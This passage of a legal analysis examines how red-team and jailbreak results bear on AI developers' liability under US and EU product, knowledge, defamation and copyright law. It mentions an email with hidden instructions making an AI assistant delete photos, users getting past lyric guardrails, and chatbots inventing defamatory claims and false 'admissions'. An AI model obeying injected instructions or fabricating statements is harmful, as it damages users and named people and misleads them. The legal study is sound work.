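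The comparison works less well for a jailbreak of a hosted chatbot, because the user types words into it as any other user would and leaves the product unchanged. A jailbreak is closer to a child working out how to open a medicine bottle. The question is then how hard a jailbreak should be, and the skill and time the tester needed are evidence on that.

### Failure to warn

A product with a sound design can still be defective if the maker doesn't warn people about a danger they wouldn't recognize. In most states the maker has to warn only of risks it knew or could have known about, so the developer's knowledge becomes relevant again. A red-team report written before the sale is good evidence of that knowledge.

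The missing warning must also have made a difference. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that a plaintiff loses if she ignored the warning label or already knew the risk. The defendants objected that Garcia hadn't alleged any history of reading warnings or restricting her son's technology. The court found it enough that Garcia alleged she would have kept her son off the app if she had known of its dangers.

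A chatbot warning would do little to prevent fraud, because the criminal wants a fake bank message and the victim never sees the chatbot. A transcript of a model writing scams therefore supports a failure-to-warn claim much less than one of a model claiming to be a licensed therapist, since a patient or parent could act on a warning about such false claims.

New York's courts treat warnings separately from design when somebody has removed a safeguard. In *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998), a meat grinder with its guard removed caught a supermarket worker's hand. The state's highest court held that the maker could be liable for failing to warn of the danger, even if *Robinson* protected it from a design claim. The developer of a downloadable model might similarly have to warn businesses that further training can weaken the model's refusals.

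### Ford's crash tests

Test results sometimes prove much more than a defect. In May 1972 a new Ford Pinto stalled on a California freeway and caught fire when a car that had braked to between 28 and 37 miles per hour hit it from behind. The driver, Lilly Gray, died, and her 13-year-old passenger, Richard Grimshaw, was severely burned. Both families sued.

*Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), a California Court of Appeal decision, describes what Ford had learned before it sold the car. Ford had crashed prototypes and production cars at 21 miles per hour, partly to see whether they would meet a proposed federal standard of 20 miles per hour, and they failed. In one test a bolt head punctured the fuel tank, and in at least one test fuel leaked into the driver's compartment.

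Ford had also tested safer designs. A tank with a rubber bladder held at 21 miles per hour, a Pinto with two strengthening beams passed at 20, and vehicles with the tank above the axle passed at 31. The beams cost $2.40 a car, and a nylon bladder cost $5.25 to $8. A $15.30 package would have made the tank safe in a collision at 34 to 38 miles per hour with a car like the one that hit Gray. Ford wanted to sell the Pinto for no more than $2,000, so the package would have added less than 1% to the price.

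These results proved that the tank could leak in an ordinary collision and that a better one was feasible, which is most of what a plaintiff needs to prove a design defect. Grimshaw also won punitive damages, which punish the defendant and required him to prove "malice". He did this by showing what managers had done with the results. Ford's engineers had sent the results to the executives who approved production. A former head of crash testing testified that those executives knew of cheap fixes and left them out to save money. At a meeting in April 1971, managers discussed a report on how much the company would save by delaying the fixes.

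The jury awarded Grimshaw about $2.5 million in compensation and $125 million in punitive damages. The trial judge cut the punitive award to $3.5 million, and the appeals court upheld the reduced sum. That court had to view the evidence in the light most favorable to Grimshaw, so its account of Ford's motives describes what the jury could reasonably have believed rather than giving a neutral history. Punitive damages are also harder to win in California today, because the state now requires clear and convincing evidence of malice.

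Ford argued that almost any design decision could look malicious, since a safer design is almost always possible. The court partly agreed, saying that the rule should refer to the probability of injury, not the possibility. It also noted that the jury had heard that Ford did not have to build the safest possible car. It still upheld the verdict, because the plaintiffs had argued that injury was virtually certain and that managers knew this from the tests.

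The probability of harm doesn't by itself distinguish Ford from a careful AI developer, however. Even at the ordinary users' success rate, the chatbot in the worked case would help cause about two frauds a year. A company that sells millions of any product can be nearly certain that someone will get hurt. Ford's conduct was worse because, in the jury's view, its managers knew of a specific flaw, had inexpensive fixes that they knew worked, and chose not to use them.

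Two red-team reports could therefore have very different effects. Suppose one shows that a chatbot stops reacting to talk of suicide after 50 messages, and that a tested fix would delay the launch by a week. If executives read it and launch on time without the fix, the plaintiff has a case like *Grimshaw*. Suppose the other shows that experts still get harmful output in 30 of 1,000 attempts after the company has fixed everything it could, and that each further filter it tried blocked more honest customers than criminals. This report is equally clear evidence that the company knew of the risk, but no maker knows how to remove that risk without blocking too many honest customers. It should not support punitive damages, and it may help the company defend the design.

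Ford's tests were also more realistic than most jailbreaks, because drivers often hit each other at 21 miles per hour. The closest equivalent for a chatbot is a test in which an ordinary prompt produces harmful output.

### The European Union's new directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026 (European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*). The 1985 directive still governs older ones. In the new directive's adopted text from the Council of the European Union, "product" includes software, so a European claimant can avoid most of the argument in *Garcia*, though perhaps not all of it, because the recitals, which explain the directive's articles, exclude mere information such as the content of an e-book. If a developer substantially modifies an old model through an update, the updated model counts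 as a new product under the directive.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. Money lost to a scammer doesn't fit easily into any of these.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider reasonably foreseeable use, including misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances, such as the predictable behavior of children. Under one recital, foreseeable use partly depends on "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". A lonely teenager telling a chatbot about suicide fits this description, but a criminal jailbreaking it to write scams probably doesn't.

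The position changes if a criminal attacks somebody else's product, for example by hiding instructions in an email that make the recipient's AI assistant delete her family photographs. If the assistant was less secure than people are entitled to expect, the developer can't reduce its liability by blaming the criminal. A tester's successful attack of this kind is better evidence of a defect than a jailbreak by a user who wanted the harmful output.

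A rival's success is weaker evidence than in America, since a court can't find a product defective solely because a better one exists. Warnings also protect the developer less, because they can't make an otherwise defective product safe. A third party who removes the safeguards from a downloadable model and then distributes it can become liable as the manufacturer of the modified version.

#### Disclosure and presumptions

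An outsider's transcript may be most useful early in a European case, when it can help make the claim plausible. Once the claimant has presented enough evidence to do that, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, which could include red-team reports and conversation logs. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. If the company doesn't comply, the court must presume that the product was defective.

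The court must also presume a defect if the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage. The directive's example of such a malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes during foreseeable use. A chatbot urging a pupil to kill herself in response to a homework question would be similar, but a harmful output that required an expert jailbreak would not.

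Another presumption, which seems likely to matter more for AI, applies when technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove. The claimant then need only show that the product was *likely* to be defective. She doesn't have to explain how the AI system works or why that makes the defect hard to prove. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions, and its own test results may be its best evidence.

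#### The defense that nobody could have found the defect

A developer can escape liability by proving that no one could have discovered the defect, even with the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge accessible at the time. What the developer itself knew is irrelevant, so one that never tested its model can't rely on its own ignorance. Member states can remove this defense for particular kinds of product.

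The developer's own red-team report can defeat the defense. If the company's testers recorded a weakness in March that injured someone in June, the company can't prove that the weakness was undiscoverable. For a hosted chatbot, even a report from after the launch can count, because the relevant period lasts as long as the company controls the product, which it does while it can still update the chatbot.

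The report has to concern the same defect, though. A finding in March that the model writes scams doesn't show that anyone could have discovered in March that it encourages eating disorders. General knowledge that people can jailbreak any model also seems too broad to defeat the defense, because otherwise the defense would never be available for AI.

A pre-launch testing report that found no harmful output gives the company only a limited defense, because a longer search might have found some. If an outsider produced the harmful output soon after the launch using published techniques, the company would have to explain why nobody could have done so before the launch. It would have a better answer if the outsider had invented a new kind of attack.

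## Proving what the developer knew

The EU's defense for undiscoverable defects does not depend on what the developer itself knew, but many American claims do. A plaintiff who wants punitive damages, or who accuses a developer of helping a criminal, usually has to show that people at the company knew a particular fact before the harm happened.

### Whose awareness counts

A company has no mind of its own, so under ordinary agency law, courts treat it as knowing what an employee knows if the fact is relevant to her job. If a red-teamer discovers that the model writes bank fraud messages, courts treat the company as knowing this too, even if she never tells her boss. They probably wouldn't if a payroll clerk read about the same flaw on a forum at home.

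Some claims require proof about particular people. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, note that courts sometimes attribute the intent of high-level officials to the corporation. For defamation of a public figure, Delaware Superior Court's *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) requires proof about the people responsible for the publication. This requirement is hard to apply when a chatbot writes the statement, because no employee sees it before the user does. Starbuck had complained to Google's legal department, and the judge refused to assume that only the engineers counted as responsible, because managing such a tool is "certainly a team effort".

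Knowledge can also be split between teams. Suppose the red team knows that a certain odd paragraph makes the model write fraud messages, and a support worker knows that one customer keeps pasting that paragraph in. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court let a jury add together what different employees knew. Other courts have refused to do this, especially when a claim requires intent. It would be a stretch to say the company intended to help this customer, but it chose how its teams share information, so its failure to connect the two facts may be evidence of carelessness.

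### From general notice to specific notice

Different documents put a company on notice of different things. The table runs roughly from the most general to the most specific:

| Evidence | What it puts the company on notice of | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Press report or research paper on AI models | People can misuse models of this kind | Whether this model has the flaw, and whether anyone at the company read about it |
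| The company's own system card | The risks that the card describes | How often the harm will happen |
| Red-team report | This version produced this output by this method | Whether any customer has done the same |
| Study of how customers use the product | Some customers do this, at roughly this rate | Which customers |
| Complaint from a user or victim | An alleged event, and perhaps a named account | Whether the complaint is true |
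| Automated alert | A possible event in an identified account | Whether the alert is right, and whether anyone read it |
| Staff review of a conversation | What this customer asked for and received | What the customer meant to do with it |

Press reports can help show that a company had *reason* to know, as they did in the New York Times's case against OpenAI, but proving actual knowledge requires more. How strongly a document proves knowledge also depends on what it contains. A complaint that "your chatbot helps scammers" is less specific than most red-team reports. But once someone at the company has read it, a complaint that names an account and attaches the conversation may be as strong evidence as a staff review.

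An unread alert may support a finding of constructive knowledge, meaning that the developer should have known about the misuse. How strongly it does so depends on how often the alerts are right. Suppose a detector flags 10,000 conversations a month for fraud and only 20 are real attempts. Each alert then has a 1 in 500 chance of being right, so leaving one unread is weak evidence that the developer should have known about a fraud attempt. If a better detector flags 25 conversations and 20 are real, each alert is 80% likely to be right, and the developer needs a good reason for not reading it.

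The two sides may also disagree about when the company first learned of a problem. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI over a man who she says stalked her with ChatGPT's help. OpenAI said it suspended his account on 8 April, when it was first informed of the situation, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. The woman alleges that she had reported him earlier and that OpenAI had promised to act. The emails between her and OpenAI should settle this. If OpenAI acknowledged an earlier report that identified the man, it had specific notice from that date, which a jailbreak transcript could not prove.

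### Anthropic's safeguards and the song lyrics

The music publishers who sued Anthropic over song lyrics used its safeguards as evidence of specific knowledge. They claimed contributory infringement, which at the time required an online service to have actual knowledge that specific infringing material was available through its system. Judge Eumi Lee dismissed the claim in March 2025, and the publishers rewrote it. Anthropic objected that they still hadn't plausibly alleged that it knew of any specific lyrics Claude had given users, or of any user who had asked for them.

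Lee rejected this objection in October 2025. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion to Dismiss First Amended Complaint* (2025), she relied on four allegations:

1. Anthropic adopted "guardrails" because it had detected specific instances of Claude producing the publishers' lyrics.
2. While developing and improving the guardrails, it collected users' prompts and Claude's outputs, including copied lyrics.
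3. Each time a request for lyrics triggered the guardrails, Anthropic became aware of that request.
4. It studied users' efforts to get around the guardrails, and cases in which the guardrails failed and Claude produced lyrics.

Lee concluded that, based on these allegations, Anthropic had actual knowledge of specific acts of infringement. She didn't decide whether "reason to know" would have been enough, because the publishers had met the stricter standard. Anthropic said the allegations were "not true". Lee replied that she had to accept them at this stage, but that the court might return to Anthropic's account later.

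Lee decided what the publishers' allegations would show if they were true, and those allegations went well beyond the existence of safeguards. The trade publication Complete Music Update overstated the decision when it reported it as a ruling that Anthropic's safety features "prove it knew" what users were doing.

A safeguard by itself shows only that a company knew of a risk, not that it knew of any particular harmful output. Anthropic could have restricted lyrics because it had read about lawsuits against its competitors, without ever seeing its model give lyrics to a user. The publishers addressed this by alleging that Anthropic acted after detecting particular outputs. If it did, internal messages from the time should mention them.

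A company doesn't know what happened in a logged conversation until somebody reads the log, so a developer that stores 20 million conversations doesn't know what is in each of them.

If a guardrail recognizes a request for lyrics and blocks the answer, the alert records a failed attempt. A thousand such alerts would show that users wanted lyrics, but not that anyone got them. The alerts would be better evidence if the guardrail flagged requests without blocking them, or if the same users tried again and succeeded.

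The alleged study of failures is the best evidence of the four, because it concerns lyrics that actually reached users. But a court would need to know whether Anthropic's researchers read individual conversations or saw only totals. A finding that the guardrails failed on 2% of lyric requests would show only general knowledge, while a list of the conversations in which they failed would show specific knowledge.

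If having safeguards were enough to prove knowledge, a company could improve its legal position by having none. Lee's reasoning creates a slightly less harmful incentive, but it may still discourage companies from studying why their safeguards fail. A court can reduce this problem by considering how the company responded to what it learned. A company that fixes a failure within a week of finding it did know about the failure, but it has a good defense if accused of ignoring it.

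The case now concerns other questions, and knowledge alone is no longer enough for contributory copyright liability, as Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) explains. In April 2026 Anthropic asked for summary judgment, arguing that users, not Anthropic, cause any lyric outputs (PayAuthors' *Anthropic asks for summary judgment against the music publishers* (2026)). At a later hearing the judge complained that she couldn't get clear answers about the categories of outputs at issue, according to Law360's *'I Can't Get An Answer'*. Her 2025 ruling is still a useful example for other claims that depend on actual knowledge, but she made no finding in it about what Anthropic knew.

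In a second suit, the publishers moved their contributory claim from Anthropic to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and another co-founder, Benjamin Mann. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *After Supreme Court's decision in Cox Communications, Concord Music changes its claim* (2026) suggests that the publishers wanted to focus on the two men's intent, and notes that they added allegations from the men's testimony in another case. A judge later dismissed the claims against Anthropic and Amodei, but let the publishers try again (Law360's *Anthropic And CEO Beat Lyric Infringement Claims, For Now*).

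### Counterfeit jewelry on eBay

In the leading case on general and specific knowledge, Tiffany sued eBay because people were selling fake Tiffany silver jewelry on its site. To measure the problem, Tiffany bought and inspected items from the site in 2004 and 2005, and found that 73.1% of the first batch and 75.5% of the second were counterfeit.

According to the 2010 appeal decision, the trial judge thought these test purchases were "methodologically flawed". He still found that a significant portion of the Tiffany silver on eBay was counterfeit, and that the company knew some of it might be. In the last six weeks of 2004, 125 buyers complained to eBay about Tiffany items they believed were fake.

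The federal appeals court in New York nevertheless ruled for eBay on the trademark claims. It held that, to be liable, a service must have more than general knowledge that people use it to sell counterfeits. In a passage quoted by the law firm Amster, Rothstein & Ebenstein, the court required some "contemporary knowledge of which particular listings are infringing" or will infringe.

If Tiffany's figures had been accurate, any given item would have been more likely fake than real. eBay still couldn't have told which ones were fake, because it never saw the jewelry, and removing every listing would have harmed honest sellers too. Similarly, a developer can't tell which of its customers are criminals from a red team's success rate, even if that rate is 75%.

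eBay also acted on the specific knowledge it did have. It removed the listings that Tiffany reported, usually within 12 hours, and suspended repeat offenders. It spent as much as $20 million a year on tools to make the site safer, including a "fraud engine" that searched listings for about 90 keywords related to Tiffany. The court gave these efforts great weight when it decided that eBay had not been wilfully blind, according to Secondary Trademark Infringement's *Summary and Analysis of Tiffany v. eBay*.

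eBay's filters helped its defense, while Anthropic's guardrails helped the plaintiffs, but the two rulings are consistent. The *Tiffany* court found that eBay had dealt with the infringements it learned of, whereas the publishers alleged that Anthropic had learned of particular infringements. The *Tiffany* court also had evidence from a trial, while Judge Lee had only a complaint.

*Tiffany* may help an AI developer less than it helped eBay. eBay would often have needed an expert to examine the jewelry, but a company that hosts a chatbot can usually read both sides of the conversation. The company may still be unable to tell whether a fake bank message is meant for fraud or for staff training, but the text alone is often enough to identify song lyrics or instructions for making a nerve agent.

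### Choosing not to know

Courts treat wilful blindness as knowledge because a company could otherwise avoid specific knowledge by never looking. The Supreme Court set out the modern test in a case about a deep fryer on which SEB held a US patent. Pentalpha, a subsidiary of Global-Tech, copied a version that SEB sold overseas, knowing it wouldn't carry US patent markings. Pentalpha then had an attorney check for patents but didn't tell him the design was a copy.

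The US Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A* (2011) requires proof that the defendant

1. believed there was a high probability that a fact existed, and
2. took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it.

The Court held that a jury could find that Pentalpha met both requirements, and it thought the company's silence towards the attorney especially revealing. But it rejected the lower court's test, under which "deliberate indifference" to a "known risk" was enough. Recklessness alone does not meet the Court's test. *Global-Tech* was a patent case, though the Congressional Research Service's *Intent Standard for Induced Patent Infringement* (2011) suggests that the test might extend to all federal crimes that require knowledge.

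Declining to test a model doesn't usually meet this standard. If nobody at the company thought of bank fraud, nobody believed the model would probably help with it. If the managers thought of it but spent the budget on testing for biological weapons risks instead, they knowingly left a risk unexamined. That may be negligent or even reckless, but they weren't trying to stay ignorant.

The reason for stopping a test also matters. A red team that stops after 1,000 attempts because its time is up hasn't deliberately avoided learning anything. But suppose the testers get the model to write six fraud messages in their first 200 attempts, and a manager tells them to stop because "we don't want this in a report". That order deliberately prevents further findings, and the six successes are a good reason to believe that more would follow. A plaintiff therefore needs the message that ended the test,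 because the number of attempts won't show why it ended.

By then the company already knows that the model can write fraud messages. The manager has avoided learning how often it does so and which weaknesses cause it, but he hasn't avoided learning about any particular customer, since a laboratory test would never have identified one. The plaintiff has to show willful blindness to the fact that her claim requires. If that fact is a particular customer's fraud, she needs evidence such as an instruction to staff not to look at that customer's account after several victims had complained about him.

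A policy of deleting conversations after 30 days is harder to judge, because it protects honest customers' privacy but also keeps the company ignorant. It would look much worse if the company had adopted it the week after its lawyers read a complaint. The law firm Klemchuk notes that the *Tiffany* court did not allow a service to be wilfully blind once it had reason to suspect infringement. A developer should therefore at least look at an account after receiving a credible report about it.

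### False statements about real people

Developers know that their chatbots sometimes make things up, and the radio host Mark Walters tried to use this knowledge to prove fault. In May 2023 a journalist, Frederick Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit. It correctly summarized the passages he pasted in. When he gave it a link instead, it replied that it couldn't open documents on the internet, but after repeated attempts it produced a summary anyway. The summary falsely stated that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Riehl worked out within about an hour and a half that this was untrue (Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025)).

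Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, arguing that it knew ChatGPT had "a proclivity to invent lies" but left it online (Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit*). OpenAI pointed to its warnings. According to an OpenAI court filing, one appeared immediately below the box where Riehl typed and warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts".

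In May 2025 the court granted summary judgment to OpenAI. It held that knowing one can make a mistake isn't negligence, because otherwise a developer would be liable for every error "no matter the care it took" (quoted in Goldman, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*). As a public figure, Walters also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. He failed to prove this, partly because he offered nothing to contradict OpenAI's expert, who testified that the company had worked hard to reduce errors.

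The court seems right that a general error rate is weak evidence about any one statement. If a chatbot is wrong in one answer out of 20, any given answer is probably true. But the rate can be much higher for some kinds of request. A red team might find that the model invents nearly all of its summaries of documents it can't open. A developer that received this finding would know that the next such summary was probably false, even if it had never heard of Walters. This kind of test could have supplied some of the evidence of knowledge that his case lacked, if he had found one from before May 2023.

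*Walters* is also a weak precedent. Walters presented no evidence of what a reasonable company would have done differently, and he admitted that the statement hadn't harmed him. *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) explains that the court gave three independent reasons for its decision: Walters hadn't proved fault, he had shown no damages, and a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Goldman thinks that such a weak case offers only limited lessons.

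#### A plaintiff who had complained first

Robert Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, has better evidence of notice. In December 2023 he posted on X, tagging Google and its chief executive, that Google's chatbot Bard was spreading falsehoods about him. A Google employee corresponded with him, but told him in February 2024 that she had been unable to help and had resigned. In July and August 2025 he wrote to Google's legal department. He then sued Google over 22 statements that its AI tools allegedly produced after those letters, including false accusations of rape and a made-up conviction for assault.

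Google relied on *Walters*, but in July 2026 Judge Adams of the Delaware Superior Court let Starbuck's case proceed. She noted that the Georgia court had ruled after discovery, and that Starbuck, unlike Walters, alleged that he had told the company about the problem beforehand. In Delaware, a claim at this stage also only has to be *possible*, which is easier to show than the plausibility required in federal court.

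Adams hadn't seen the letters, and their contents will matter. If they quoted the rape accusation, Google had specific notice of that falsehood. If they complained only about Bard linking him to a white supremacist, Google knew that its tools had been wrong about Starbuck but not that they would produce the rape accusation. Even that notice would be more specific than any Walters proved, because Google could have checked its tools' output about one named man.

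Starbuck also offered output elicited from Google's AI as evidence of Google's intent. He alleges that the output included admissions of a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike, and of giving false statements about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he was asking the court to believe an AI that, by his own account, constantly lied about him. Adams accepted the admissions for now because she couldn't rule out that the AI understood its own design and had described it accurately.

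A model's admissions about what its developer knew should carry almost no weight at trial without other evidence. A language model can produce a confident confession as easily as a false report of a criminal conviction, and it doesn't ordinarily have access to its developer's motives or to other users' conversations. Google could ask a preserved copy of the model the same question 50 times, and if the number of users changed with each answer, the number was made up.

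Notice also matters in a suit by Wolf River Electric, a Minnesota solar company. The company alleges that Google's AI Overview, the summary above its search results, falsely stated that the state's attorney general had sued it. Google said that it "acted quickly to fix" the problem after learning of it, but a search in November 2025 still brought up a false statement about the company, according to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*. The later error is better evidence of fault than the earlier one because Google already knew that its tool had made false statements about Wolf River. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reports that a federal court sent the case back to state court in January 2026.

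A claimant in Germany who only wants false statements stopped may not need to prove that the developer knew about them. In 2026 a Munich court granted a temporary injunction against false claims in Google's AI Overviews, and Google said it would appeal (Security Management).

### The worked case before and after a complaint

In the worked case, suppose the company's red team commissioned all three tests, and its report reached the head of safety on 1 March, two weeks before release. On release day, the company therefore knew that the model could write bank fraud messages, that experts got past the safeguards in 30 of 1,000 attempts, and that an ordinary user had got past them once.

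The more customers the company expected to ask for such messages, the surer it could be that some would get them. Suppose its records from an earlier model suggested 200,000 requests a year. Even at the lowest plausible rate for ordinary users, 1 in 40,000, it should have expected about five messages, and the chance of at least one was over 99%. But only one message in 100 leads to a fraud, so the chance of any fraud from those five was about 5%. At the measured rate of 1 in 1,000, the chance of any fraud was about 87%. The report is therefore much stronger proof that the company knew its model would write fraud messages than that it knew someone would lose money.

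A complaint can change this quickly:

| Date | What happens | What the company knows |
|---|---|---|
| 15 March | It releases the model | Some customers will probably get fraud messages |
| 2 May | A customer uses one to defraud his first victim | The same as before |
| 9 May | The victim's bank sends the company the message | Somebody may have used its model for this fraud |
| 10 May | An employee finds the message in a customer's conversation | Which customer got it |
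| 24 May | The same customer, whose account is still open, defrauds a second victim | This customer has probably committed fraud and could do it again |

The first victim can prove only that the company had general knowledge, however alarming the red team's report is. The second victim has much better evidence, because the company had two weeks to close an account it had linked to a fraud. She should ask for the bank's letter and the record of the employee's search before she pays an expert to make the model produce harmful output again.

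The answer would be different if another customer had committed the second fraud with the same jailbreak. The company would have known about the weakness, which would help the second victim argue that it was careless not to repair it, but it wouldn't have known about the customer. If nobody had searched for the message after the bank wrote, the company might not have known even about the first customer. The failure to search could be an oversight by a busy support team, but if a manager had told the team not to search because he expected to find the fraudster, the second victim could argue that the company was wilfully blind.

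## Copyright liability for tools with lawful and unlawful uses

In the worked case, the company knew by 10 May which customer had used its model for fraud, and it left his account open. Under American copyright law, that much knowledge of a customer's infringement would not be enough to make a company liable for helping him infringe. Since March 2026, a plaintiff claiming contributory infringement, which makes one party liable for another's copying, has had to prove that the company *intended* people to use its service to infringe.

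The Supreme Court developed this rule in three cases, about a video recorder, file-sharing software and internet access. People used all three both lawfully and unlawfully, as they do with chatbots.

### Sony's video recorder

Universal and Disney sued Sony over the Betamax, the first video recorder for home use. They argued that viewers infringed copyright by taping programs, and that Sony was liable because it had sold them the recorders. Ochoa (2026), in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*, reports that the studios nearly won. An appeals court ruled for them, and the Supreme Court justices at first voted five to four in their favor, but Justice O'Connor then changed her mind.

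In *Sony v. Universal* (1984), the Supreme Court ruled for Sony, five to four. It borrowed a rule from patent law that protects people who sell ordinary goods which some buyers use to infringe. Under that rule, Sony was not liable if its Betamax video recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses". The Court found that it was, because some copyright owners, including the main sports leagues and the children's presenter Fred Rogers, didn't mind viewers taping their broadcasts. The Court also held that taping a program to watch later was fair use, even without the copyright owner's permission.

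The Court wanted to protect copyright without letting film studios control the sale of a machine that people also used for other things. It found no precedent in copyright law for holding sellers liable just because they should have known that customers might make unlawful copies.

Both sides in such a case rely on what the product can do. The studios could show that a Betamax copied films, but Sony could answer that it also recorded a children's program for a family to watch after work, and under the Court's rule one substantial lawful use was enough to defeat the studios' claim. A plaintiff who proves that a chatbot can reproduce a newspaper article is in the studios' position, since the developer can easily show that the chatbot also drafts letters and explains algebra.

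How much lawful use a product needs is less certain. Ochoa points out that the Court worded its test three ways in three consecutive sentences. One required the product to be "widely used" for legitimate purposes, which takes evidence of what customers do to show. The next required only that it be capable of substantial lawful use. A general-purpose chatbot passes under either wording, but the difference could matter for a narrower product, such as a model that writes only in the style of one living novelist.

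### Grokster's file-sharing software

Napster's software let people copy songs from each other's computers, using a central index that Napster ran. In 2001, a federal appeals court held that Napster was probably liable for its users' infringement, and the service then shut down. Two successors, Grokster and StreamCast, distributed file-sharing software that didn't need a central index, so they couldn't control how people used it. A lower court held that *Sony* protected them, even though people used the software mainly to infringe.

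The Supreme Court reversed in *MGM v. Grokster* (2005). It now explained *Sony* as a rule about intent. If a product has substantial lawful uses, a court can't presume from its design that the seller wants people to infringe, but it can consider other evidence of what the seller wanted. A company that promotes its product for infringement is liable for inducement, however many lawful uses the product has. According to Ochoa, the Court relied on three kinds of evidence:

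1. Both companies tried to attract former Napster users, who were a known source of demand for infringing copies.
2. Neither company tried to develop filters or other tools to reduce infringement.
3. Both earned money from advertisements shown in the software, so they earned more when people used it more.

The Court added that the second kind would not be enough by itself. The third can't prove much alone either, because every business that sells advertising earns more when more people use its product. The companies' pursuit of Napster's customers seems to have mattered most, since it showed which use they hoped for.

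Elicitation evidence mostly belongs with the second kind. A tester who gets whole articles out of a chatbot in a few minutes has shown that its filters are weak or missing. This can strengthen a case that already includes evidence of encouragement, but it can't replace that evidence.

### Cox's internet connections

Lower courts also used a broader rule dating from 1971. They held a company liable if it knew of infringement and materially contributed to it, whether or not it wanted the infringement. Under this rule, a jury ordered the internet provider Cox to pay $1 billion.

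Cox had about 6 million subscribers. A group of music companies led by Sony Music hired a firm called MarkMonitor to find people sharing songs illegally. In about two years, MarkMonitor sent Cox 163,148 notices, each identifying an internet address on Cox's network that someone had used to infringe. Cox sent warnings, then temporarily suspended service, and after 13 notices it would consider ending a subscriber's service. It cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement, but hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. Sony also cited messages in which Cox's employees seemed to care more about subscribers' payments than about the notices. Cox replied that its warnings and suspensions had ended 98% of the infringement it was told about.

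The jury awarded just under $100,000 for each of 10,017 songs and recordings. An appeals court ordered the damages recalculated but agreed that Cox was liable, because it had kept supplying people it knew were infringing.

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc., et al. v. Sony Music Entertainment et al* (2026), all nine justices ruled for Cox. Justice Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable for a user's infringement only if it intended people to use its service that way. A plaintiff can prove this intent in only two ways:

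1. The provider *induced* infringement, meaning that it actively encouraged it through specific acts, as Grokster had.
2. The provider's service is *tailored* to infringement, meaning that it has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use.

Thomas reasoned that the Copyright Act doesn't expressly make anyone liable for another person's infringement, and that Congress usually says so when it wants such liability. The Court therefore declined to go beyond the two kinds of liability its earlier decisions had recognized, which match those in the patent statute. Cox had not encouraged anyone to infringe, and people use the internet for many things besides infringement.

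The 163,148 notices sent to Cox were better evidence of misuse than a red team's report would be, because each one recorded something that had apparently happened on a paying subscriber's connection. Since those notices could not prove that Cox intended infringement, a few hundred red-team transcripts can't prove that a chatbot company intended it.

Wilful blindness doesn't help the plaintiff either, because under *Cox* she would lose even if she proved actual knowledge.

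#### Justice Sotomayor's separate opinion

Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justice Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but thought the majority had narrowed the law without explaining why. The Court had said in *Grokster* that *Sony* did not rule out other kinds of fault-based liability from judge-made common law. In her view, these included aiding and abetting.

Sotomayor also accused the majority of undoing a bargain Congress had made. A 1998 law protects internet providers from some copyright claims if they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. She saw little reason for a provider to keep such a policy if it wouldn't be liable anyway. Under the majority's rule, she wrote, a provider could sell a connection without risking liability even to a customer who said his last provider had cut him off for years of piracy. Thomas answered that the law only created defenses and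 did not make anyone liable.

Bercu (2026), in *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony*, defends the decision and denies that the Court told internet providers to ignore infringement. Bercu is right about that, but the point doesn't answer Sotomayor's complaint that providers now have little to lose by ignoring it.

Under her own approach, a court could sometimes infer intent from knowledge, if a company was substantially certain that a particular person would do wrong and helped that person anyway. Cox did not know enough to support that inference, because a notice identified an internet connection, and the infringer could have been anyone in the household or a neighbor with the Wi-Fi password.

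A chatbot company would find it harder to use this excuse, since many of its accounts have only one user. If its staff had read a customer's conversations and were almost certain that he would keep copying articles, Sotomayor's approach might make the company liable. But only two justices supported that approach, so a plaintiff can't rely on it.

### What a test can still prove

Suppose the model in the worked case wrote out paywalled news articles instead of bank messages, and the three tests gave the same results. The publisher suing the company might have several kinds of evidence, which would have different value under the old rule and under *Cox*:

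| Evidence | Under the old rule | Under *Cox* |
|---|---|---|
| The company's experts got articles in 30 of 1,000 attempts | Some evidence that it had reason to know users could | Almost none of intent |
| Staff found a customer copying articles and left his account open | Strong evidence of knowledge | Not enough alone |
| A manager removed a working filter to keep customers who wanted the articles | Strong evidence of knowledge | Good evidence of intent, especially with similar advertising |
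| An advertisement promised "any paywalled story, free" | Strong evidence of knowledge | Strong evidence of inducement |
| The company sold a separate tool that only copied paywalled articles | Strong evidence of knowledge | Strong evidence that the tool was tailored to infringement |

The testers who removed the safeguards got an article in 900 of 1,000 attempts, but this doesn't prove that the model is tailored to infringement. They asked only for articles, so their results don't show what else the model can do. To prove that it had no significant lawful use, they would have had to show that it couldn't do ordinary work, such as translating a menu or correcting an essay, which any general-purpose chatbot can do.

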